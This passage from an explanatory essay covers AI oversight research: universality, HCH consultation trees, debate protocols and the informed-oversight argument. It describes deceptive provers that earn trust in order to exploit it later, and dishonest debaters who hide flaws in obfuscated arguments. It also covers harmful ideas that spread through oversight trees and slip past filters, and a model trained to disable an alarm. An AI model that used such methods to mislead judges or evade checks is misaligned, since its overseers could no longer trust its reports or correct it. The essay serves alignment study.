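Christiano suggested that the tree could still reason about the uncheckable claims as a Bayesian, choosing between a bold and a cautious hypothesis as it did with the matrix. Here the bold hypothesis is that the process behind the claims outputs true statements, and the cautious one is that it does so only in cases people can check.

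Dai objected that the cautious hypothesis could end up with a probability of almost 50%. That would be unsafe in a scheme that relied on many such judgments, so he thought the probability should be negligible. Christiano asked where the 50% came from. If the tree started with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of the bold hypothesis, the cautious one would have a probability of only 0.1%. But Dai was right to worry about repetition, since a 0.1% risk in each of a hundred independent processes adds up to about 10%.

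Christiano also thought that such a process probably wouldn't be catastrophic unless it was trying to push the system off course. A prover that is bad at uncheckable conjectures will make mistakes about them, but those mistakes won't be chosen to do the most damage. The dangerous prover earns people's trust in order to exploit it later, and the tree would have to know about that plan to dominate the prover.

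Dai then asked whether an overseer only needs to understand a model well enough to rule out that it is doing something malign. Christiano answered that the overseer must understand what facts the model knows. This requirement doesn't depend on what counts as malign, but it is still less demanding than understanding everything the model does.

His example was linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Suppose a program fits a line to the sale prices of 1,000 houses and finds that each extra square metre adds $3,000. Someone who has the data and can read the result probably knows everything the program knows. But running the regression is much easier than choosing the line by hand.

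The regression example also helps with another of Dai's worries. Gradient descent trains a model by repeatedly making small adjustments that improve its score. Dai suggested that an overseer who understood everything the model was doing would in effect be programming it by hand, adjusting it from a random starting point towards the desired behaviour. Other ways of programming it could then be much more efficient, and it would be unclear why anyone should use machine learning. But a person can know what a regression model knows without being able to design it herself. Regression is a favourable case, though, because people have labelled its inputs, whereas the tree may need a bridging hypothesis for the quantities inside a neural network.

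### Rejecting whatever takes too long to understand

Another commenter on Zhu's post suggested a weaker rule, though they didn't think Christiano was proposing it. The tree gets kN steps to understand a computation with a budget of N steps, and treats the computation as problematic if that isn't enough. This limits the tree's work. With k at 5, the tree would spend at most 50 million hours on the ten-million-hour prover, even if understanding it fully would take 500 billion.

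However, a tree that follows the rule no longer matches every computation, and it may have to forgo the most capable provers while less cautious rivals use them. The rule also requires the tree to notice when it has failed to understand something, but the overseer who read the plagiarised story could follow every sentence and had no sign that anything was missing.

The rule is less of a burden in mathematics than elsewhere. A tree can reject everything a prover suggests except the theorems whose proofs it can check, and it can check a proof without knowing how the prover found it.

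### What a certificate leaves out

AI provers now produce such proofs in large numbers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts that solved or made progress on 372 open problems. About 45% came with some code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that checking a formal proof means tracing every step down to the basic rules of logic. Hales values mathematics for its consistency and unparalleled reliability, which this kind of checking directly supports.

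Someone still has to understand what the computer has checked. On the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't include a statement of the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. Even reading a statement can take a lot of work. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones.

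The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that mathematics can be checked well before people understand it. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open for over 160 years. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the proof with the AI model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked it. But Alpöge released no paper explaining the proof. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, says a written version would be 60,000 pages long.

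A tree could check this proof too. If a copy of a person could check one line a minute, which is optimistic, checking the proof would take about 283,000 hours of work, or 140 working years. The person at the top could then be confident that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but perhaps no copy could explain to her why it is true.

Many mathematicians find this unsatisfying. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that academic mathematics is about understanding, and that current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but considers believing them on that basis close to an appeal to authority. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that large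 numbers of unexamined manuscripts use up the attention this requires. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, want to reserve the word "proof" for something people can share, understand and gain insight from.

Universality doesn't depend on who is right about the word. A tree with the certificate knows as much as the prover about whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. But the prover may also know things that help with other questions. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's results could use them to do many new things. A prover that can already use those ideas has an advantage over a tree that holds only the certificates.

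A commenter on *Towards formalizing universality* raised the case of a prover that searches through proofs at random. Such a search involves no ideas, so once someone has checked the proofs there is nothing more to learn from it. OpenAI's model presumably has some ability to pick promising approaches, since it spent an average of only about three hours per result. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. Of the approximately 4,000 problems OpenAI gave the model, roughly 3,600 produced no published result. If a technique nearly worked on forty of those, the model might have good reason to expect it to work on a related problem, but no certificate would contain that expectation.

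People can sometimes recover the ideas quickly. The October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the full one, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had worked out the proof's ideas within two weeks. Alexander Dunn, one of the experts, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas"; mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts. It relied partly on techniques that Dunn and a colleague had pioneered, so they already had much of the library that Letovsky's kind of understanding requires.

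The claimed proof of the full Riemann hypothesis may be much harder to digest. Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Neither case gives a value for k, because the experts' time and the computers' time are in different units. The experts are also studying a finished proof, which may contain few of the hunches the AI followed or abandoned while looking for it.

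## An argument whose flaw nobody can find, and what idealised debates can decide

Much of the overhead that worried Wei Dai would vanish if a tree could search perfectly. Nobody can build such a tree, but theorems about perfect debaters, which don't hold for real ones, give some idea of what universality could achieve at best.

### Three systems with perfect search

*Towards formalizing universality* suggests three idealised systems that might be universal. One is debate under perfect play, in which two debaters argue before a human judge, for longer if C is more complex. Christiano hopes that a debate of n rounds would dominate any fast computation with n − 1 rounds of alternation, meaning rounds in which one side picks its best move against the other's best reply. A debate with one extra round would then be enough to oversee another debate.

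Max-HCH is a tree of consultations in which people judge answers instead of writing them. For each subquestion, a perfect search considers every possible answer and returns the one that a person would rate highest after consulting the rest of the tree.

In HCH with advice, people write their own answers but get a hint. The tree does two jobs, which Christiano calls Info and Answer. Info(a, Q) rates how much a string of text a would help with a question Q. A perfect search finds the string a* with the highest rating, among strings about as long as a description of C, and the system's answer is

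A[C](Q) = Answer(Q, a*).

None of these systems has to do the search itself. Suppose C tries a trillion programs before it finds f, a 40-bit program that predicts floods well. The best advice string could be f, and the people could then use their whole budget to follow f's steps, check its record and work out what its quantities mean. Similarly, if C weighs ten thousand considerations, a perfect debater needs to mention only the one that decides the question, plus any that the opponent's replies make relevant.

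The people still have to understand what the search finds, and the string they rate highest may be convincing but false. Reading arbitrarily complex text would probably also make them behave badly, so Christiano would restrict people to small inputs in all three systems.

### What perfect debaters can settle

To study which problems debate can settle, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H. Alone, H can solve only problems that are easy to compute. If a debater, Alice, may give H one statement, such as a completed sudoku, H can also settle problems whose solutions are easy to check, the class NP. If an opponent, Bob, may reply, H can settle whether Alice has a statement that survives every possible reply. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect debaters can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class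 of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponential time.

For example, suppose Alice says how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰⁰. She must also say how many lie in each half of that range, and the two counts must add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the counts is wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 1,000 splits a single number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge only has to do some addition and one easy test, although counting the primes one by one would be infeasible.

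The judge may need to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits that a judge must read. Suppose a calculation consists of about a billion elementary operations, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob gives the location of one that he says is wrong. The judge reads 30 bits for the location, one for Alice's result there and two for the inputs, which makes 33 in total. More generally, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that perfect debaters can settle essentially any problem in PSPACE while the judge reads a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

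This kind of debate has trouble with arguments that depend on something too large to describe to the judge. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues met a small version of this problem in 2019, when they had people debate physics puzzles before lay judges (*Writeup*). In a puzzle about an iceberg with an air bubble inside, a dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills over. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but the conclusion follows only if it means the ice and the air together. The debater could defend whichever step the opponent challenged by choosing the meaning that made it correct.

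Their remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy doesn't know what has happened since, so it can't choose whichever meaning has become convenient. A dishonest debater therefore has to settle every detail in advance or risk a contradiction that the opponent can show to the judge. In theory, this extends the class of problems that debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

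### From formal problems to beliefs

With this much power, a perfect debate could establish the output of any computation that finishes in exponential time, but dominating the computation's beliefs is harder.

Under the PSPACE theorem, each problem in the class has some judging algorithm H that makes the honest debater win, and H can differ from problem to problem. A human judge has fixed blind spots, and perfect play before that judge shows only which debater they would end up favouring. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as "analogies only".

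Many beliefs also aren't answers to formal problems. If the atoms in Alice and Bob's room follow deterministic rules, a debate can settle where a particular atom will be after exponentially many steps. To settle whether Alice is about to walk out, the judge also needs a bridging hypothesis that connects the atoms to Alice and some way to recognise that it is right, and the theorem doesn't provide either of these.

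In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge gained through step-by-step reasoning from knowledge gained by generalising from data. Debate mainly verifies the first kind. If C trusts a matrix because its forecasts have been good, the debaters may have no chain of steps to examine.

Dominance also concerns probabilities, and a debate scored only by who wins can reward inaccurate ones. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98% and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano fix this by replacing wins with a score that penalises confident mistakes heavily enough that the honest probability earns the best score on average.

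### A thousand steps and one mistake

Bob could refute a false count of primes because he knew which half of the count was wrong. A real debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where the error is.

Suppose Alice claims that N, a number of about 600 digits, is prime. Bob runs a quick test which shows that N is not prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the whole numbers from 2 to the square root of N into 1,024 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of N. If N is the product of two different primes, exactly one of these claims is false. She can choose the ranges so that, as far as anyone can tell, the factor is equally likely to be in any of them. Each claim is then about 99.9% likely to be true. Bob knows that there is a mistake somewhere, but to find it he would have to make real progress towards factoring N.

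Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. But in 2020 they reported that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct a similar argument for every physics question they were studying. They call these obfuscated arguments.

A general recipe produces arguments whose flaw nobody can find. To defend a false claim F, someone can choose a statement S that is as likely to be true as false, then argue for "S" and "if S, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and a reader who doesn't know whether S is true can't tell which. With a little care about how to split each claim, ten rounds of splitting leave 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false.

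An honest argument can look the same to the judge as a dishonest one. For example, an honest argument might have 1,024 steps, all correct, while a dishonest one of the same length has a single mistake. In both cases, one debater defends every step, and the other says there is probably a mistake but can't find it. If the judge checks 20 steps of the dishonest argument at random, there is a 98% chance of missing the mistake. For a 95% chance of finding it, the judge would have to check 973 steps.

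An expert might recognise the dishonest argument by its style, perhaps because after hundreds of physics problems this way of dividing one up feels wrong, but have no way to convince a layperson. Honest arguments in the experiments were also long. In one pair, each argument had about 30 parts when the debaters had expanded less than half of it, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the right side.

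Perfect debaters don't have this problem, because one of them would find the mistake. For debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support only conclusions in a complexity class called MA. These conclusions have arguments short enough to write out in full, which a judge can check quickly using random choices. For longer arguments, the judge needs another reason to trust the conclusion, such as knowing that it would still hold if the argument contained a few mistakes.

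Arguments whose flaws nobody can find are a problem for the practical version of universality. Suppose C solves a physics puzzle using concepts it learned from thousands of other puzzles, and the only argument a layperson can follow has 1,024 delicate steps. If A accepts arguments like this, it will also accept false ones, but if it rejects them, C knows something that A doesn't. The same problem affects a tree of people. Someone may split a question into subquestions that the copies below can't answer reliably, and the resulting tree can look just like a good one unless somebody examines all of it.

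### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids obfuscation by having one debater, Alice, record every step as she carries out a set of instructions. Where the instructions call for human judgment, she records her prediction of what a person would say. The other debater, Bob, then points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the instructions take T steps, the honest debater needs only slightly more than T steps of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments doesn't grow with T.

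One example is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The instructions exclude studies with clear methodological flaws, and deciding whether a study has one takes judgment. Alice predicts that three-quarters of human raters would find such a flaw in a certain study. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks raters about that study and checks whether about three-quarters of them find one.

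Two competing debaters are necessary here. Complexity theorists have proved that a weak verifier can check a single powerful prover on any problem in PSPACE, but those methods need an exact mathematical description of what counts as correct. They don't work in general if part of that description is a black box, such as human judgment.

When human answers vary, the guarantee also requires that small errors don't accumulate. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors assume that if the probability of each human answer changes by at most ε, the probability of the final conclusion changes by less than Kε. The number of human judgments grows with K², so for instructions with a million steps, the method saves effort only if K is well below 1,000. That number can be large even when K is a small constant. With K at 1, the published protocol requires millions of ratings of the disputed step.

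For universality, this would let A match anything C knows, as long as a human-checkable argument for it is short enough for A to write out. The blow-up factor k is then roughly the length of that argument divided by the work C did. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* acknowledges that this could be very large. A model may have learned shortcuts from its training data, while the human-checkable version of its reasoning could be about as long as the data. If the number of steps in the human-checkable version is the square of the number in C, a computation of a million steps needs an argument of a trillion. In that case k is a million, and it grows with the length of C's computation, as Dai feared.

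Writing out the AI's own million steps and expanding only the disputed one into a million human steps would take two million steps, instead of the trillion needed to expand them all. But Bob must know which step to dispute, and in an obfuscated argument he can't tell.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting Bob set a trap. He multiplies two primes he has chosen, then asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If she confidently gives the wrong answer, he can prove it, which shows that she claims to know things she doesn't. The trap works only if Bob can build a convincing question around an answer he already has, and he can't always do that. For example, if the problem is to find an input for which a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input, outputs all zeros, Bob would have to solve the problem himself to make a question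 with a known answer.

### Making Alice find the mistake

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, still divides a claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. The process repeats until a person can judge the remaining claim. In each round, Alice gains points if Bob's new estimates are inconsistent with his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if she gets the direction wrong. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's new estimates.

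Suppose Alice divides a false claim into four subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim Alice chooses, his estimate is too low by 0.25 if it is true, which happens three times in four, and too high by 0.75 if it is false. Because Alice can't find the false subclaim either, these errors cancel out on average. She gains nothing by betting in either direction, so the obfuscated argument fails.

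Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with a limited multiple of Alice's computing power, can keep her average gain from dishonesty close to zero over many questions. That multiple includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims she may use at once. The factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof constructs Bob's strategy using the true answers, so it shows that a good strategy of modest size exists, but it still has to be found in training.

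An honest Alice must also be able to answer every subquestion herself, and her argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose two-thirds of studies find a drug effective, and Alice claims that most do. A critic has to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4.

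The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. If Alice splits each claim into two parts that must both be true, ρ is 2. Ten rounds then produce 1,024 final claims, and training needs on the order of 1,024 debates, which is no better than checking the claims at random. If she gives three sound lines of evidence for each claim, any two of which would be enough, ρ is 1.5. Ten rounds then produce 59,049 final claims, but training needs only on the order of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, debates.

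Redundant arguments can take much less work to verify than their size suggests, while long chains with no redundancy still take a lot. If Alice has only an unstable argument, the protocol can reject it even when it is correct and both debaters know the answer. This failure is safe for oversight, but C may still know something that A can't establish. Mathematical proofs are typical unstable arguments because one wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and using debate for the rest.

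The proof relies on a property that closely resembles dominance. On average over questions, tests that use Alice's abilities can distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth by at most a small margin δ. If such a test picks out a class containing a fraction s of the questions, Bob's average error on that class is at most δ/s. With δ at 1%, the error is at most ten percentage points on a class containing a tenth of the questions, but the bound allows any error on a class containing one question in a thousand.

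Dominance allows no predictable error even on rare questions, so an excellent average record is not enough. An assessor who learns that a question concerns a backdoor may still have reason to distrust A. One could ask for a smaller δ, but Bob's work grows as 1/δ², so making δ a thousand times smaller would take a million times as much work.

In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in their earlier version's definition of stability that had affected the main theorem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) then introduced a protocol with worst-case guarantees, which hold for every question, not just on average. In this protocol, honesty is the best strategy whatever the other debater does, whereas the prover-estimator result assumes that Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds. Worst-case guarantees are closer to what universality needs, because an assessor couldn't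 find a rare class of questions on which they fail.

They still concern questions whose answers debaters can justify by argument. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) observes that research on overseeing powerful AI generally assumes there is some way to certify the right answer, and argues that the theory should centre on learning. Without an account of learning, a debate may establish exactly what C's matrix contains but give the judge no more reason to believe the entries that nobody has tested.

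## A tree that checks its own consultations

In a debate, at least one side may be trying to mislead the judge. Everyone in a tree of consultations is a copy of the same well-meaning person, but a large enough tree could still contain a process that works against her. If each person asks ten questions, a tree of about a hundred levels contains some 10¹⁰⁰ consultations. Ideas that the copies tend to repeat could spread through the tree whether or not they are true or good. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who has explained Christiano's work on universality, expects this selection among ideas to be much stronger than the natural selection that produced humans.

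### How an idea could take over

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gives the example of a copy far down the tree who ignores her question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, then adds an argument. If the copy above her finds this compelling, she passes it on instead of answering her own question.

Suppose each copy passes on about a tenth of what she reads. Over ten levels, an ordinary finding has one chance in ten billion of reaching the top, while a message that 90% of readers pass on has a 35% chance. Over a hundred levels, the message's chance falls to about 0.00003. But if one copy in a billion at the bottom writes such a message, the bottom level contains about 10⁹¹ of these messages. A reader who receives two of them picks the more compelling one, so the messages that reach the top have been selected many times for being compelling.

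Ideas can spread through a group because they are true, but also because they seem urgent or flattering. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano warns that the patterns a group selects may become powerful agents that pursue goals and resist correction. He says a group can also start pursuing a goal by accident. One copy of the person works out what the user wants, and another works out which action best serves those wants. Each step is harmless on its own, but together they may form an agent that no longer defers to the user. Christiano thinks good sense is not enough to avoid this, and that the person would also need to understand which kinds of optimisation are dangerous.

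Wei Dai questioned how far the problems of human institutions carry over to a tree, since many come from members having different interests. Wentworth replied that selection happens whatever people intend. Even well-meaning people tend to leave out evidence against their own answers, and a one-sided answer is more likely to convince the next reader. How bad this gets depends on how often such answers arise and how well people resist them, and nobody has run a tree large enough to find out.

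### Giving everyone small questions

Some failures are bad luck. Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A tree of 1.1 billion days would contain about 1,100 such days. Other copies can outvote one who has a bad day, but voting doesn't help if the cause is an argument that would persuade any of them, because ten copies who read it would all turn to sabotage.

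His remedy is to split questions until the pieces are too simple to contain an attack. For instance, if a certain phrase makes the person behave badly, giving each copy a single word ensures that no copy reads the phrase. He measures the complexity of a question Q by −log μ(Q), where μ(Q) is the probability that he would come up with Q if he picked a question at random. Half the time, he would pick one by imagining a bigger question and taking one of its subquestions.

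A subquestion such as "when did this happen?" could come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. This makes it more probable than either of those questions, and therefore simpler. If a question has sixteen subquestions, each is simpler than the original as long as nobody could guess the original from it with a probability above 1 in 32, which means each must leave out about five bits of information.

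People could then test whether the simple questions are safe. Someone who invents a question every thirty seconds produces about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people produce two million. Christiano suspects that a deliberate search would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. On that estimate, the ten people could match a test of 100 million random questions in between 18 days and five years. He would feel fairly safe relying on 100 million random questions to contain no attack, but fairly unsafe if the number were 10³⁰.

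The tree would lose the editor's ability to spot an invented memoir. It would also get worse at translation, because no copy would read a whole French sentence, and eventually it might only be able to recommend a dictionary.

It may also fail to stop a harmful process, because the process can be spread across many people. The clerks who ran the plagiarist's program each did a harmless step. If copies can store results and look up one another's, their simple steps can together carry out any program, including one that an attacker has hidden in the original question. Attackers do something similar to ordinary software when they chain together fragments of its own code. Small questions also make the process harder to notice, because each copy sees little of it.

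### A filter made from the same tree

Christiano proposes having the tree check itself with two procedures, Filter and filtered-HCH. Filter receives a transcript, a record of all the questions, subquestions and answers that led to an answer. It queries filtered-HCH for the best argument that something in the transcript is wrong, then queries it again to determine whether the transcript is a problem given that argument.

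Filtered-HCH works like HCH, except that it sends its subquestions to filtered-HCH and gives the transcript to Filter before it answers. If the transcript fails the check, filtered-HCH returns a symbol that means "no answer". In Wentworth's example, Filter might point out that the urgent message never addresses the question the copy was given.

The two procedures call each other because examining a long transcript requires a tree, and an ordinary tree might be misled by the same idea as the tree it was checking. A checker also treats the whole transcript as text from a possibly hostile source, whereas a copy who is answering a question trusts the reports she receives.

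A filter like this could still miss a clever trick. Suppose a harmful process hides a false figure in a long table, and readers miss it because they skip long tables. If the trick works for a reason other than luck, something in the process reflects this habit, and a reasonable ascription would credit the process with "knowing" about it. If filtered-HCH is universal for computations that smaller trees can carry out, Filter knows about it too and can reject the transcript.

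The argument is less direct when an idea spreads through selection, without anything having planned its success. As with the lookup table that replaced a deceptive AI, C must include the process that produced the idea, which may extend far beyond the transcript Filter is examining. Checking at every level should weaken the selection, because Filter would remove most bad ideas early. But any bad ideas that Filter reliably misses would face less competition.

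*Universality and the "Filter"* describes a failure that involves no harmful process. In Hayes's parable, a trusted team of social planners proposes to turn everyone's skin blue because this scores well on the team's measures of welfare. A human council guesses that the aim is to end discrimination by skin colour, and approves. The treatment makes some people ill and destroys customs that involve oiling the skin. A third of the world's skin is blue before anyone stops the project.

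In a second version of the story, a procedure called Info searches health data and literature for the most useful ways to find a problem with the plan. Another procedure, Trouble, uses them to judge the plan unacceptable, and the planners stop after the fourth person. Hayes's filter thus looks for objections outside the planners' own terms.

Universality wouldn't supply this breadth by itself. It would ensure that the filter knew whatever the planners knew, but the planners already knew about the allergic reactions and considered them a minor drawback. The filter also needs to know things the planners don't, and to judge better what counts as a problem. Hayes acknowledges that "useful" and "problematic" still need definitions, and would barely say that the filter exists yet.

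### Three checks and a majority vote

Even a universal filter can go wrong by chance, so Christiano repeats the check three times and takes the majority verdict. Suppose that a tree with a budget of n hours goes bad with probability ε = 0.0001, regardless of the question. A check that dominates this tree needs kn hours, where k is the blow-up factor, so it has k times as many chances to go bad. Its failure rate is about kε. If checks fail independently, and one that hasn't gone bad always catches a bad transcript, the proportion of bad transcripts that pass is

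3(kε)² − 2(kε)³.

When k is 10, each check goes bad one time in a thousand, and about 3 in a million bad transcripts pass. When k is 100, about 300 in a million pass.

That last figure is three times ε, but it is a proportion of bad transcripts, while ε is a proportion of all transcripts. If transcripts go bad only by accident, a harmful answer emerges about three times in 100 million, which is still a great improvement. But if an attacker can choose questions that always produce a bad transcript, then with k at 100 the attacker would succeed more often than the original tree failed by accident. Keeping the attacker's success rate below ε requires a k below about 58.

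If k grows with the size of the tree, as Dai feared it might, the filter eventually becomes much less useful. At k = 5,000, each check would go bad about 39% of the time, and a third of bad transcripts would pass.

A majority vote suits the filter because the question "is there a problem?" has only two answers. In an earlier scheme by Christiano, three copies each proposed an action and then voted on the proposals. Honest copies may propose different good plans, which makes it harder for them to agree. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies with good answers can't recognise one another's as good, no vote can reduce the failure rate below 1%.

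The filter can also reject good answers. If it wrongly rejects 1% of transcripts, a tree with 1,111 consultations loses about eleven answers, though a copy who gets no answer can ask in another way. The filter might also reject whatever looks strange, which would be more serious because universality requires the tree to use unfamiliar methods that work.

### Inputs that defeat every check

The calculation depends heavily on the checks failing independently. Suppose 1% of bad transcripts contain an argument that would persuade any copy that nothing is wrong. All three checks would fail on those transcripts, so just over 1% of bad transcripts would pass instead of three in a million. Five independent checks would lower the rate to one in 100 million, but with these arguments it would still be 1%. An attacker, or selection within the tree, could make such arguments much more common.

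Shah said he particularly didn't understand how Christiano meant to deal with such inputs. He understood Christiano to be hoping that a harmful process running on top of well-meaning people could corrupt only a small part of the computation at a time. A small filtered tree could then examine that part, and would itself be too small for the process to run in.

Suppose the process can't run in a tree of fewer than 1,000 hours, and a 50-hour stretch of the transcript is enough to reveal it. If k is 10, a 500-hour tree can check that stretch safely, but if k is 100, the check needs a 5,000-hour tree, which is large enough for the process to run. The defence also doesn't stop an argument that one person can read and believe in a few minutes. Only the restriction to small questions can keep that out.

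Shah declined to give an opinion on the scheme as a whole. He wanted a more concrete example of how harmful optimisation could arise on top of HCH when every person sees only inputs that are safe for her. This is a fair request, because without such an example it is hard to tell what the filter would have to detect or how large a tree the process would need.

### Whether the argument is circular

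Filter has to be universal to make the tree safe, but it is itself the same kind of tree. If a harmful idea has already taken over filtered-HCH, Filter's verdicts can't be relied on.

Budgets can avoid circular reasoning by making each tree rely only on smaller ones. A lone person who answers a small question is safe if testing has shown that such questions contain no attacks. If filtered trees up to a certain size are safe and universal, they can check a slightly larger tree, which can then help to check an even larger one.

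However, every step of this argument requires the smaller trees to be universal as well as safe. Safety doesn't imply universality, because an honest tree may fail to understand an alien method. A tree also can't be universal without being safe, because an assessor has no reason to trust answers that a harmful process controls. A proof would have to establish both properties together at every size, but Christiano's argument assumes universality.

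The budgets make that assumption more demanding than it looks. A check's budget has to cover the checks on its own work, since otherwise each check would need a larger budget than the last and the process would never end. With k at 10, a tree that spends 100 hours on a question needs a total of 3,100 hours, because each of its three checks gets 1,000. Each check must divide its 1,000 hours in the same proportion, which leaves about 32 for studying the 100-hour transcript. Raising k doesn't help much, because the time for study always stays below a third of the time spent on the transcript. The check therefore can't redo the work and has to search for the few passages that matter. A perfect search could plausibly find them, but a practical filter might never do so.

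Testing the filter could provide some evidence without assuming universality. If testers planted a thousand harmful messages in transcripts and the filter caught them all, the testers could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 0.3% of messages of that kind. They would learn much less about messages that no tester could have written, which a very large tree might produce through selection.

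## A trained AI that knows more than it says

A filter that checks a tree of people has their reports to work with. An overseer who trains a neural network has the network's outputs, a record of its training and billions of numbers inside it that nobody wrote. In the practical version of universality, the overseer may use all of these. *Towards formalizing universality* suggests, for example, a debate in which the debaters share the network's weights and internal activity throughout its training. Christiano wanted a universal overseer mainly because of an argument about what such training would produce.

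### The informed-oversight argument

Let U(a) be how good action a would really be for the people running the training. As before, 𝔼¹ stands for the overseer's beliefs, 𝔼² for the model's, and 𝔼 for the assessor's. The argument has four steps.

1. The overseer rewards each action with its own estimate of how good the action is, so r(a) = 𝔼¹[U(a)].
2. The model takes the action with the highest reward. If it takes a when it could have taken b, then r(a) > r(b), leaving ties aside.
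3. The overseer therefore expects a to be better than b, which means that 𝔼¹[U(a) − U(b)] > 0.
4. The overseer dominates the model, so the assessor adopts the overseer's estimate even after learning Φ, which includes the fact that r(a) > r(b) and may include anything else about what the overseer and the model believe:

𝔼[U(a) − U(b) | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[U(a) − U(b)] | Φ] > 0.

If we are the assessor, we too expect a to be better than b. The same reasoning applies to every alternative, so we expect the model to have taken the best action available.

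Only the fourth step uses universality, and an overseer with an excellent record can fail it. Suppose a company trains a model to protect its network, and the model chooses among 1,000 plans. The overseer judges 999 of them correctly and rates none of those above 0.95. The other plan disables the alarm. The overseer predicts that the alarm will stay quiet, concludes that nobody will break in, and rates the plan at 0.99. The model always chooses that plan because it has the highest rating, so the overseer trains the model to disable the alarm. An assessor who learned what the model predicted would happen to the alarm would reject the 0.99 rating, so this overseer doesn't dominate the model.

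Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives an earlier version of the argument. An estimate is efficient relative to an AI if the AI can't predict the direction of the estimate's errors. If the reward is an efficient estimate of an action's value in this sense, then maximising reward is the same as maximising value from the AI's perspective. Universality replaces the AI's perspective with the assessor's, which matters because the people deciding whether to run the AI need their own reason to trust it.

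The argument assumes that the overseer can estimate U, which means it can answer "how good would this be for us?" It also assumes that training succeeds, so that the model takes the action with the highest reward in new situations as well as familiar ones. Finally, it assumes that the overseer dominates everything that shaped the model's choice, including the training process, for the same reason that it must dominate whatever filled in a deceptive lookup table.

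The overseer must also run on a practical amount of compute. Christiano points out that it can use ten times as much compute as the model if it judges well under a tenth of the model's actions. With a blow-up factor of 5, judging one action in a hundred adds 5% to the compute needed to run the model. With a factor of 5,000, the model and overseer together use 51 times as much compute as the model alone.

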